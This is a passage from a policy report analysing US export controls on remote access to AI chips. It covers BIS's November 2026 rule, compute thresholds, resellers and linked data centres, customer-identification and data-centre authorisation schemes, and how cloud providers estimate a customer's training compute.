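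It is less clear whether a provider should count its restricted customers together. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s at the same site. Each would be well below the threshold, but together they would exceed it. BIS's summary of the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. A cautious provider would count the two companies together.

### When two sites count as one

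The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if a network, which can be purely digital, lets them pool machines, share work and copy data so that they operate as one.

The two Japanese sites do all of this, so the subsidiary's combined 12.64 million TPP exceeds the threshold. If the sites were independent, neither would reach it.

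This improves on the EAR's definition of a supercomputer, which doesn't cover the same two sites because they are in separate buildings. A customer usually cares more about whether it can use the chips together than about whether they are in the same building.

To deal with the limit, the provider could apply for a licence or take 41 chips away from the subsidiary, which would leave it with 759 chips and just under 12 million TPP. It could also run the sites separately, but then it couldn't use idle chips at one site to relieve a queue at the other. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

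The description of a link leaves some cases unclear. A provider might copy data between two sites as a backup but never move jobs between them. If linked sites must share resources, balance work and copy data, these two probably don't qualify. A large cloud company, by contrast, connects data centres across several continents. If those connections count as links, a Chinese customer's use of the cloud worldwide might be added into one total. Otherwise, the customer could have just under 12 million TPP at each site.

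The customer might also link the sites itself. Suppose the subsidiary rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and used its own software to distribute work among them. It would have 7,000 chips with a combined TPP of about 111 million, more than nine times the threshold, but each provider would supply only about 11.1 million, which is below the threshold. The providers wouldn't necessarily know about each other, so even if BIS considered the sites linked, it would be hard to show that any provider knew they were.

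Splitting the work between sites would slow down a large training run, but it would matter much less for running a finished model or testing many small ones.

### When customers change after the chips arrive

Section 744.24 also applies to changes of use after chips are delivered. Otherwise, a provider could easily avoid the licence requirement by filling its data centre, waiting a month and then signing up the Chinese company. According to BIS, if a data centre abroad starts providing a significant volume of computing power to restricted companies, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence.

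The legal basis for this is the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in end use within a foreign country. Serving restricted companies above the threshold is now a controlled end use, so if the Japanese provider began using its chips to serve them, the change would be a transfer even though the chips stayed in their racks. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale.

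This argument is neater than saying that the customer has received the chips, because it lets BIS control what the provider does with its hardware while keeping its older view that renting out computing power is generally a service. Wiley similarly writes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it.

A provider may need to build the threshold into its ordering software as a limit. Suppose a new Chinese customer has 750 H100s across the two sites, with a combined TPP of 11.85 million. If the scheduler automatically adds 20 more, the total rises to about 12.17 million. The provider would have needed a licence before adding those chips, so it can't let this customer add chips on demand as other customers can.

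Resellers make it harder for a provider to measure a customer's total access. A Chinese company might rent 700 chips directly and another 80 through a reseller. The provider would see 11.06 million TPP on the company's own account, but the company's total access would be 12.32 million. The word "indirect" covers the 80 resold chips, but the provider can't count them unless the reseller reveals who its customers are.

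### Customers who were already there

The subsidiary in the example signed up before the rule existed. For cases like this, BIS gave data centres 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027. A provider that wants to keep supplying restricted companies above the threshold must get a licence by then or "face future export restrictions".

That is an unusual penalty. BIS doesn't say in this phrase that continuing the service would itself break the law, perhaps because no obvious new transfer occurs when an existing customer keeps using the same chips in the same way. The threat could still be effective, since a provider that can't buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will struggle to compete.

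Providers had also received a more relaxed message in May. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that, "until further notice", it didn't require genuine data centre operators that otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using or servicing installed chips. The guidance was about supplying chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, so it didn't approve remote access by their customers. But an operator might reasonably have expected more than 90 days to change long contracts.

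The 90 days apply to services that existed before the rule. Morrison Foerster notes a separate, conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way.

BIS will review applications under the new end-use control case by case. A licence requirement therefore doesn't automatically end the subsidiary's contract, though the provider can't count on getting approval in time.

### Data centres in the United States

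BIS says the new control covers data centres "wherever located", but it applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An American company that buys H100s for a data centre in Virginia does none of these things, so it could apparently rent all of them to a company in Shanghai without a licence under section 744.24.

This gap is strange because Virginia is where US authorities could most easily inspect the machines or demand the provider's records. It exists because the rule is tied to transfers of chips. The customer in Shanghai gets the same computing power from Virginia as from Osaka, but only the Osaka chips have been exported or reexported.

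The phrase "wherever located" might matter if a provider linked a site in Virginia to one in Canada. BIS could argue that the customer's chips at both sites count towards the threshold when the provider ships new chips to Canada. That would control the shipment to Canada, but the provider still wouldn't need a licence to rent out the Virginia chips alone.

American providers must still follow US sanctions and the older restrictions on what US persons may support, but neither prevents them from renting chips to an ordinary Chinese business.

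### The exception for shopping and social media

The end-use control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which BIS says don't pose the same national security threat.

Alibaba runs large online shops and ByteDance runs TikTok, so this exception lets two of the best-known renters keep some ordinary business without a licence. But the chips used to choose TikTok videos can also train a language model, and the provider may not be able to tell when the customer switches.

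The exception could decide the Japanese case if exempt chips don't count towards the threshold. Suppose the subsidiary uses 100 of its 800 H100s to recommend products. The other 700 have a total TPP of about 11.06 million, which is below the threshold. The provider would then have to know how many chips were doing each kind of work and have some assurance that the numbers stayed the same.

### Licences for five countries

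The rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This requirement depends on the destination, so the 12 million threshold doesn't apply. Even if no Chinese company ever used the chip, a supplier would generally need a licence to send a single H100 to a university in Kuala Lumpur, but not to one in Tokyo.

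Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so a cluster that Oracle runs in Malaysia for ByteDance could still need a licence under section 744.24.

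The extra requirement lets BIS examine data centres before they open and set conditions on who may use the chips. BIS still cannot do either for most shipments to Japan.

BIS says it chose the countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If a country tolerates evasion of the rule, BIS threatens it with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a worse position in the US export control system.

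Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule does not set out the evidence for this risk country by country. It also asks why the government needs new licence requirements if it could enforce the old ones better. There is at least some public evidence for Malaysia and Singapore, including the trade figures and the Megaspeed investigation. The case for including Brazil is harder to judge from what BIS has published.

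Better enforcement could reduce smuggling, but it would not have stopped a rental that the rules allowed.

### Reactions to the rule

*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the measure as a crackdown that could end South-East Asia's data centre boom. A Korean news report, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), quotes Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, who told Bloomberg shortly before the rule appeared that tighter US controls would reduce demand for AI computing in the region's new and existing data centres. The report says Ong expected Malaysia to be hit particularly hard.

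Malaysia has a lot at stake because its data centre industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government nevertheless told data centres to follow the US rules, and it had already said it was considering a law to supervise them and their use of advanced chips. Singapore's ministries said they were consulting affected companies. They also said they "do not condone" companies using links to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, as EconoTimes reports.

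In response to fears about trade, the US government says it still wants foreign customers to use American technology for legitimate business. The case-by-case review and the exemptions for recommender systems and American companies partly support this. They don't help a local provider whose business depends on Chinese AI companies, but BIS intended to reduce that business. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in such data centres.

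John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

Other criticism concerns who wrote the rule. BIS's press release says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, directed the work and wrote the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Having outside authors doesn't make the rule invalid or badly written, but BIS's staff will have to interpret its terms and decide on the licences.

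The government also put the 132-page rule into force before asking for comments. According to Johnson, the Commerce Department relied on its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of BIS's powers. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but existing services need licences four weeks after that. Even if BIS changes the threshold or the definition of linked sites in response to comments, providers may already have cancelled contracts or rebuilt their networks.

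A warning period would have had drawbacks too, because companies could have rushed to buy chips and sign up customers before the rule took effect. BIS had already warned them in a 2025 policy statement that some remote training might need a licence, though the statement covered a much narrower set of uses than the rule.

Lawyers also dispute what the rule implies about the past. Morrison Foerster finds some of BIS's statements about earlier data centres contestable and advises companies to consider raising their concerns. BIS sees the new control as an extension of the old ones, but a company that followed the usual reading of the old rules could worry if BIS now suggests that its rentals were never allowed.

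### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct approach. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, and neither has become law.

The House bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS control remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It would define remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. BIS could then require a licence for the rental without first finding that the item had been shipped or its end use had changed.

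Under the bill, BIS could directly regulate the subsidiary's account in the Japanese example. It could also regulate a Chinese customer of a data centre in Virginia, which is probably the bill's most important addition to the November rule. BIS could cover existing customers more easily too, because it would no longer need to treat their use as a new transfer.

The bill would not by itself require anyone to get a licence. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which customers and how much computing power to control. It would face the same problems with resellers and linked sites, and it could choose the same 12 million threshold.

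The bill's sponsors say that BIS lacks the power to require licences for remote access. The November rule makes this claim look less persuasive, since BIS now controls many of the same rentals. But the claim can still be consistent with the rule, because the rule controls transfers of chips, while the bill would control their use.

A provider challenging the rule might cite the bill as evidence that Congress hadn't yet given BIS this power, but US courts usually give little weight to what later legislators say about an older law. Passing the bill would remove much of the uncertainty for future rules, though it wouldn't settle whether companies broke the old ones.

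The main dispute about the Senate bill is which cloud services it should cover. IAPS objects that the bill's definition covers only infrastructure as a service and leaves out managed platforms.

If the Chinese subsidiary rents 400 H100s with no software installed and adds its own training software, the Senate definition clearly covers the rental. If the provider installs the software and the subsidiary uploads only its data, the rental looks more like platform as a service, and the Senate bill might not apply even though the same chips could produce the same model.

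A very broad definition, by contrast, would cover too much. A person in Paris who asks a chatbot a question is also using chips over a network, and hardly anyone thinks each question should need an export licence. BIS could exempt such uses, but providers would have to rely on it to set sensible limits after the law had passed.

Congress could avoid some of this by defining the service by what the customer can do with it. A law might cover any service that lets a restricted company train a model above a certain size, whoever manages the software. Providers would then need a way to measure the training, which is harder than checking whether they rented out an empty server.

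The November rule is based on how much computing power a restricted company gets, rather than on NIST's categories. It handles the managed platform better than the Senate bill does, because the 400 chips count no matter who installs the training software. The rule is less clear about how to count the computing power used by a Chinese company that buys answers from a model running on thousands of shared chips. The company gets only a small, constantly changing share of the chips' output, and the phrase "direct or indirect access" gives a provider little help in converting that share into TPP.

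## Can checks on customers and data centres replace checks on shipments?

To follow the November 2026 rule, the Japanese provider has to know who its customers are, who owns them and whether they are renting for somebody else.

Two kinds of scheme would make cloud providers find out systematically who uses their chips. Customer identification, which banks call "know your customer", requires a provider to establish who its customers are and who owns them. Under facility authorisation, a government approves a data centre in advance, subject to conditions on its security, chips and customers.

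Checks on customers and checks on data centres both create duties that continue after the chips arrive. But neither could fully replace shipment controls, because the US government's main leverage over a foreign provider is its power to stop the provider from getting more chips.

### Identifying the largest customers

In 2023, American cloud companies had no general duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed one for customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading AI model. They wanted to close the gap in export controls, and also to give the US government early warning of sudden advances in AI. The scheme would work like this:

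1. The government sets a threshold in total operations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out each customer's total without looking at its data.
2. The provider keeps a running total for each customer, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its owners, and checks the details against official registers. It also asks what the computing power is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it.
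4. The provider reports customers that fit a high-risk profile. Warning signs include unclear funding, directors with ties to a country of concern, and large flows of data to or from one.
5. The government can order the provider to pause or stop the service.

Counting total operations avoids a weakness of the November 2026 threshold, which ignores how long a customer rents the chips.

However, Egan and Heim suggested a high starting threshold, equal to the computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The Chinese subsidiary's 800 H100s would need about ten months at top speed to perform that many, and perhaps two years in practice. Unless its contract committed it to that much computing from the start, the subsidiary could avoid the detailed checks until it reached the threshold, even though it exceeds the November 2026 threshold on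 its first day. The reseller's 160 chips would take at least four years.

Egan and Heim chose a high threshold so that only a handful of customers would face the checks. They expected most customers to be far below or far above it. They acknowledged that some dangerous models need much less computing power, and thought other safeguards should deal with those.

They also opposed banning all Chinese customers, because they feared this would lose American companies business and push China towards its own chips. They recommended requiring licences for companies on the Entity List that wanted to exceed the threshold, and using the information from the checks to decide whether to add more restrictions.

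### The 2024 proposal

In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, that would cover many more customers but require less information about each. The rule responded to hackers who rented American servers, attacked someone and moved to new servers before investigators caught up. An executive order of January 2021 directed the department to require identity checks, and another in October 2023 added requirements covering foreign resellers and the training of large AI models.

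The proposal applied to every American provider of infrastructure as a service, including American resellers. It had no minimum amount of computing power, and even free trials counted. Providers would have had to:

- collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses it used
- verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign owners, by any method that gave the provider a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were
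- keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used its account
- certify every year that their procedures were up to date, and state how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer
- report certain large training runs by foreign customers.

The Secretary of Commerce could also have restricted the accounts of particular foreigners, or of people in a whole country, if there was evidence that they used American servers for cyberattacks.

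Under the 2024 proposal, the customer in Shanghai who rents chips in Virginia would have had to identify itself. The November 2026 rule apparently doesn't cover that rental, so the two rules would have complemented each other. But the proposal would not have applied to the two sites in Japan, because the provider isn't American, or even if the provider were the Japanese subsidiary of an American cloud company. Commenters had argued that covering foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the 2021 order, and the department agreed to leave them out.

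This limitation has become more important since 2024. Egan and Heim also expected their scheme to fall mainly on a few large American companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. But the chips in the largest reported rentals by Chinese customers belonged to providers in Japan, Indonesia and elsewhere in South-East Asia.

The online entry for *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order on which the duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training were based. The rest of the rule was based on the 2021 order, which Trump had signed in his first term.

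### Who owns the customer?

Both schemes involve identifying a customer's beneficial owners, the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it. US export rules are instead based on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

The two tests can give different results. The 25% test would identify a Chinese investor who owns 40% of a Singapore start-up, but the headquarters test can miss that investor. If five Chinese investors own 20% each, none reaches 25%, and the provider might not learn about any of them. If a subsidiary's Chinese parent has thousands of small shareholders, there may be no 25% owner to find, even though the group is plainly Chinese. The provider could name the executives who control the subsidiary, but it would also need to ask about the parent.

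BIS used another test, ownership, in its Affiliates Rule of September 2025. The rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed companies (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). A provider that only compared its customers' names with the list would miss these companies. After trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, with the option of extending the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

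A provider that has identified its customers for one purpose may still lack the facts it needs for another. It could sensibly collect each customer's whole chain of ownership once, including stakes below 25%, and apply each test to that record.

All of these tests depend on truthful documents. Suppose a restricted company pays a lawyer in Singapore to set up a company there, and a local businessman agrees to appear as its only owner. The new company has a real registration number, a real address and an owner who can show a passport. A provider that checks all three will reasonably but wrongly believe that the businessman is the real owner.

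Egan and Heim hoped that registers of company owners, including one that the US Treasury opened in January 2024, would help with this. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it. Egan and Heim also suggested that officials investigate some customers themselves. This seems more promising for the largest rentals, because there are few of them. A shell company with no staff or products that wants to rent 10,000 chips should attract attention even if its paperwork is valid.

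### The reseller's customers

The reseller in Japan is harder to deal with, because identifying it correctly doesn't reveal who is using its chips.

The 2024 proposal tried to extend the duty to identify customers to resellers. If the provider were an American company that ran the two sites itself, the reseller would have to identify its own customers to the same standard as the provider. If Commerce asked for the reseller's written procedures, the provider would have ten days to supply them. The provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller was not following those procedures.

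This is better than ignoring resellers, but it has two gaps. The proposal defined a foreign reseller as someone with an account at an American provider. If one of the reseller's customers resells access to the chips, that second reseller may have no account with the American provider, so the duty to check customers may not apply to it. The first reseller would know the second one's name but nothing about its customers.

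The other gap is that the reseller describes its procedures to the provider but doesn't name its customers. Without names, the provider can't add the chips a Chinese company rents through the reseller to those the company rents from the provider directly. To apply the November 2026 threshold, the provider would need at least the names of the reseller's restricted customers and the number of chips each one has. Resellers may resist sharing this list because the provider could use it to take their customers.

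Cost is probably not the main reason for weak checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that checking a new foreign account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39 in staff time. Writing the procedures would cost about $9,400, and each update between $4,900 and $13,200. By comparison, renting out the reseller's 160 H100s at $2 an hour per chip would bring in about $2.8 million a year.

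The twenty-minute estimate may be too low for the customers that matter most. That is plenty of time to confirm that a university exists, but probably not to trace a company's owners through three countries.

The estimated cost to the whole industry ran from about $271,000 to $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because the department didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure assumes 25 providers, and the high one adds every telecommunications reseller in the United States. Neither includes costs to foreign resellers.

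Incentives are a bigger problem than cost. A reseller that turns away a suspicious customer loses the revenue and, if nobody inspects its records, gains nothing. Restricted customers will also look for the provider that asks the fewest questions. Commerce refused to exempt small companies for a similar reason, since hackers could have moved to them.

### Customers spread over several providers

Checks by individual providers also miss a restricted company that splits its order among several providers, even if it gives each one its real name.

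Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to catch this. One method is private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their customer lists.

American competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals, so Egan and Heim recommended official guidance and perhaps legal protection. The method would also fail if the company used a different shell company with each provider, because the lists would have nothing in common.

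Alternatively, providers could report large customers to a government, which would add up each customer's use across providers. The 2024 proposal would have left the identity records with the providers, so Commerce could not have done this routinely. For the November 2026 threshold, such reports would be more useful than further identity checks, because even an honest provider can't see what its competitors rent out.

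### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have been checking customers for decades, and Egan and Heim describe several difficulties that cloud companies could expect too.

American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing them. In 1985, regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Banks then reported far more transactions, and customers became more evasive. Some divided their money among several days or accounts to avoid the reports required for transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. A cloud customer could avoid a reporting threshold in the same way by renting 700 chips from each of ten providers.

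The checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that complying with financial crime rules in 2022 cost $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide. The US figure is over 200 times the highest estimate for the 2024 cloud proposal, though banks have far more customers and transactions. The US agency that enforces the banking rules had a proposed budget of $229 million for 2024, with funding for 350 staff.

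It is much less clear what the checks catch. Egan and Heim give no figure. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seized or froze well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That is a poor result for such an expensive system, although the figure leaves out some benefits, because the checks also discourage some criminals from using banks and give investigators records to follow.

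Cloud providers may do better with the largest customers. A criminal can move $9,000 without the bank noticing, but renting 36,000 chips takes months of negotiation. Small rentals are more like ordinary bank transfers. The two servers that the military-linked university in Xi'an rented would be easy to hide among thousands of similar orders.

The known rentals can't show how well identity checks would work. Until November 2026, most Chinese companies could rent chips abroad lawfully, so they had little reason to disguise themselves. If providers must now refuse some of them, more will try to hide who they are.

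### Conditions on chips sold to China

BIS already requires checks on remote users for some chips going to China itself. In January 2026, when BIS agreed to consider licences for the H200 and less advanced chips case by case, it attached conditions about who could use them over a network. To qualify, the seller has to:

- confirm that no military user or company on the Entity List will have remote access
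- obtain a description of the buyer's customer checks and send it to BIS
- list any intended infrastructure customers who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there
- describe the physical security of the site
- if the buyer rents out the chips, verify its promises about the models that customers train on them.

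Unlike shipment controls, those promises cover the models trained on the hardware as well as the hardware itself. The buyer and its customers must not transfer a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to users not disclosed on the licence, or without BIS's authorisation, and they must not let barred users run the model remotely.

The condition on weights could cause problems in practice, because Chinese companies often publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition seems to forbid this for models trained on the licensed chips, unless BIS agrees.

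The conditions would forbid the kind of rental that the university in Xi'an arranged, because the university is on the Entity List. But they rely heavily on the buyer's honesty, because the seller gets most of the information from the buyer, which would lose sales by turning customers away. The list of remote users also dates from the licence application, and the rule has no procedure for updating it when customers change. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant facts, but American officials can't inspect a data centre in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

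A Chinese data centre that buys H200s has to disclose its remote users in China before the chips leave the United States, but the Japanese provider could receive the same chips without naming anyone, as long as its supplier didn't know of a restricted use.

### Approving a whole data centre

Checking every customer is less important if the government already trusts the company that runs the data centre. In September 2024, BIS created the Data Center Validated End User programme, based on an older programme for trusted buyers in China and India. The operator of a foreign data centre could apply once and undergo a review of its ownership, security and customers. If BIS approved the operator, suppliers could send it controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the operator had to send BIS reports and allow inspections. The programme was most useful in places such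 as the Gulf states, where AI chips already needed licences.

Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) proposed making such approvals central to the worldwide trade in AI chips. It would have required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for the United States' closest partners and approved data centres. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes two types of approval.

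Universal authorisations were for companies from the United States or 18 close partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. One approval would let a company build data centres almost anywhere outside D:5 countries and Macau, as long as it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new one. The company could put at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

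An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 outside the partner countries, but no more than 70,000 of those in Malaysia.

A national authorisation was for companies from most other countries. It covered one country at a time and set a limit on the company's chips there, which rose every quarter until 2027. Buyers without an authorisation could rely on smaller allowances:

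| Limit under the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's imports in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National authorisation, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Licensed chips for most non-partner countries, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National authorisation, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A country could double its limit of 50,000 H100s by giving the US government security assurances. Chips under a national authorisation didn't count towards that limit, so approval was very valuable to large operators.

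### Security and customers

Approved operators would have had to meet security standards designed for sensitive US government data and have an outside assessor certify them every year. The rule banned windows in server areas and required each site to have either guards on patrol at all times or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. It also required operators to vet anyone with unescorted access, plan for attempts to seize the chips, and account for the chips at each site twice a year.

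One condition required operators to store the weights of the most powerful unpublished models on devices that no other organisation used. But the processors that trained or ran those models could still serve different customers in turn.

These measures would make it harder to steal a model or smuggle chips out of a data centre, but they would do little to stop a restricted company from renting computing power there as an ordinary customer.

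The conditions on customers were lighter. A company applying for a national authorisation had to list its current and potential customers, and once authorised it had to list its current customers every six months. If the Japanese reseller rented from such a company, the list would name the reseller but might not name the reseller's customers. A customer who rented chips from February to May might not count as current by July.

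Operators with either authorisation also needed permission to train the most powerful unpublished models for companies based outside the partner countries. This category covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Operators could rent out chips to run a finished model or to do limited further training on an existing one.

Japan was a partner country, so the Japanese provider could have used an exception without becoming an approved operator, but it would have had to sign a similar promise about training. The Chinese subsidiary's 800 H100s would need about four years at top speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the promise would hardly have affected the subsidiary. ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwells could perform that many in about a month, even at 40% of their top speed.

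The location shares were instead meant to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, where governments could inspect it and a hostile state was unlikely to seize it. But like the allowances for countries, they did not depend on who was using the chips. The American company in the example could have installed its full allowance of 70,000 chips in Malaysia and rented them all to one Chinese customer to run finished models.

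The system never had a proper trial. Two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no evidence of how many operators would have met the security standards or whether BIS could have reviewed all the applications and reports.

### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration dropped the worldwide system but made similar arrangements with individual Gulf states. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run data centres there. The UAE promised stronger protection against the diversion of American technology.

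In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not spell out in its announcement.

Customer checks work better when American companies run the machines, because the US government can demand the companies' records and punish them directly. A negotiated agreement can also give American officials access to a site that would otherwise be closed to them.

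Outsiders can't easily judge individual deals. The AI Diffusion Rule's conditions were public, so readers could see that national operators had to report their customers and could work out which customers the reports would miss. Rules about customers matter more than the number of guards at a data centre, but for the Gulf approvals it isn't publicly clear whether G42 and Humain have to name their resellers' customers, or what happens if a Chinese company rents the chips through a reseller.

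### What still depends on shipments

Customer checks can identify who wants to use a provider's chips, but they can't show whether all the chips are still in the data centre. A dishonest provider could identify every customer correctly and still sell 200 chips to smugglers. Inspections and regular chip counts could reveal this, but the government would need shipment records to know how many chips the provider received.

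Shipment controls also give foreign providers a reason to cooperate. Egan and Heim preferred to persuade other countries to adopt similar checks, and suggested an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. They warned that if the United States acted alone, some customers would move to countries with weaker rules. But they noted that the United States could ultimately enforce the checks by withholding chips.

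If an approved operator broke the conditions of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS could revoke its authorisation and refuse it new chips, but the chips already installed would keep working. This threat is therefore strongest before delivery. A company that needed new chips every year would have a lot to lose, but one that had already bought enough for a five-year contract might decide that the contract was worth more than its authorisation.

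The November 2026 rule gives the Japanese provider a reason to check its customers, but BIS will find it much easier to insist on regular reports if the provider wants another 2,000 chips.

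## Can a provider tell what a customer is computing?

The Japanese provider can learn from identity checks that the subsidiary has a Chinese parent, but not whether the subsidiary is training a shopping model or a military one. Some researchers have therefore proposed that cloud providers also watch what their customers compute, without reading their data. A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done and can probably tell whether the customer is training a model, but it usually can't tell what the model is for.

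### What the provider records

Cloud providers already collect a good deal of information, mostly for billing and maintenance. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used published privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers to work out what it includes. For the subsidiary, the records would look roughly like this:

| Record | Why the provider keeps it | What the provider can learn |
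|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated | Billing | The subsidiary has 400 H100s at each site, and the network joins them |
| Hours | Billing | When it held each server, but not whether the chips were busy |
| Power draw | Maintenance | How hard the servers are working, and how this changes over time |
| Network traffic | Maintenance and billing | Which servers are working together, and how much data enters and leaves |
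| Storage | Billing | How much data the subsidiary keeps, but not what it is |
| Activity of processors and memory inside each chip | Tuning and fault-finding (only some providers collect it) | Roughly what kind of program is running |

A provider doesn't normally see a customer's code, training data, training settings or finished model. On an ordinary virtual machine, the provider controls the hypervisor and could often look inside, but its contracts and internal controls forbid this unless the customer agrees, the machine needs repair or the law compels it. On bare metal, the customer installs all the software, so the provider may also lose the readings from inside the server and have only those from the power supply and the network.

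A provider can tell more about what a customer is computing on a managed platform, because the provider runs the training software and may know the size of the model. A company that wanted to hide its work would probably rent bare machines instead.

### From chip-hours to operations

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer has performed. Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued under the EU's AI Act give the usual formula:

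operations = number of chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches on average. It is well below 100% in practice because chips have to wait for data and for each other. Heim and colleagues assume 34% in one example and the Commission assumes 50% in another, so 40% is a reasonable figure for the subsidiary. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, and an H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion operations per second:

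800 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The European Union and the United States have both used thresholds of this kind. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the main ones, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* adds a lower figure that helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

| Threshold | Operations | The subsidiary's 90 days | Time to reach it with 800 H100s |
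|---|---|---|---|
| EU: sign of a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 25 times the threshold | Under 4 days |
| EU: presumption of "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 25% | About 1 year |
| US: reporting duty under the 2023 executive order, since revoked | 10²⁶ | 2.5% | About 10 years |

In three months, the subsidiary could train a model that the EU would treat as general-purpose, but not one that the EU would presume to be among the most dangerous. Reaching the old American threshold in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, 16 times as many as the provider owns.

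These thresholds put duties on the company that develops the model. They aren't export controls, and unlike the November 2026 rule's TPP threshold, they measure work done instead of capacity.

The estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁴ could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the subsidiary's software used 8-bit numbers, the chips' top speed would double, and so would the estimate. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the length of the numbers, and expects developers to get within 30% of the true figure. An outsider with only the billing records often can't get that close, because it doesn't know the settings the developer used.

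The Commission counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the computing used to generate private training data toward a model's training compute, but not safety tests, exploratory research or failed experiments with generated data. All of these look much the same on an electricity meter, so the provider's total is best read as an upper limit on the computing used for any single model the customer trained there. That limit does not hold if the customer brought in a model partly trained elsewhere.

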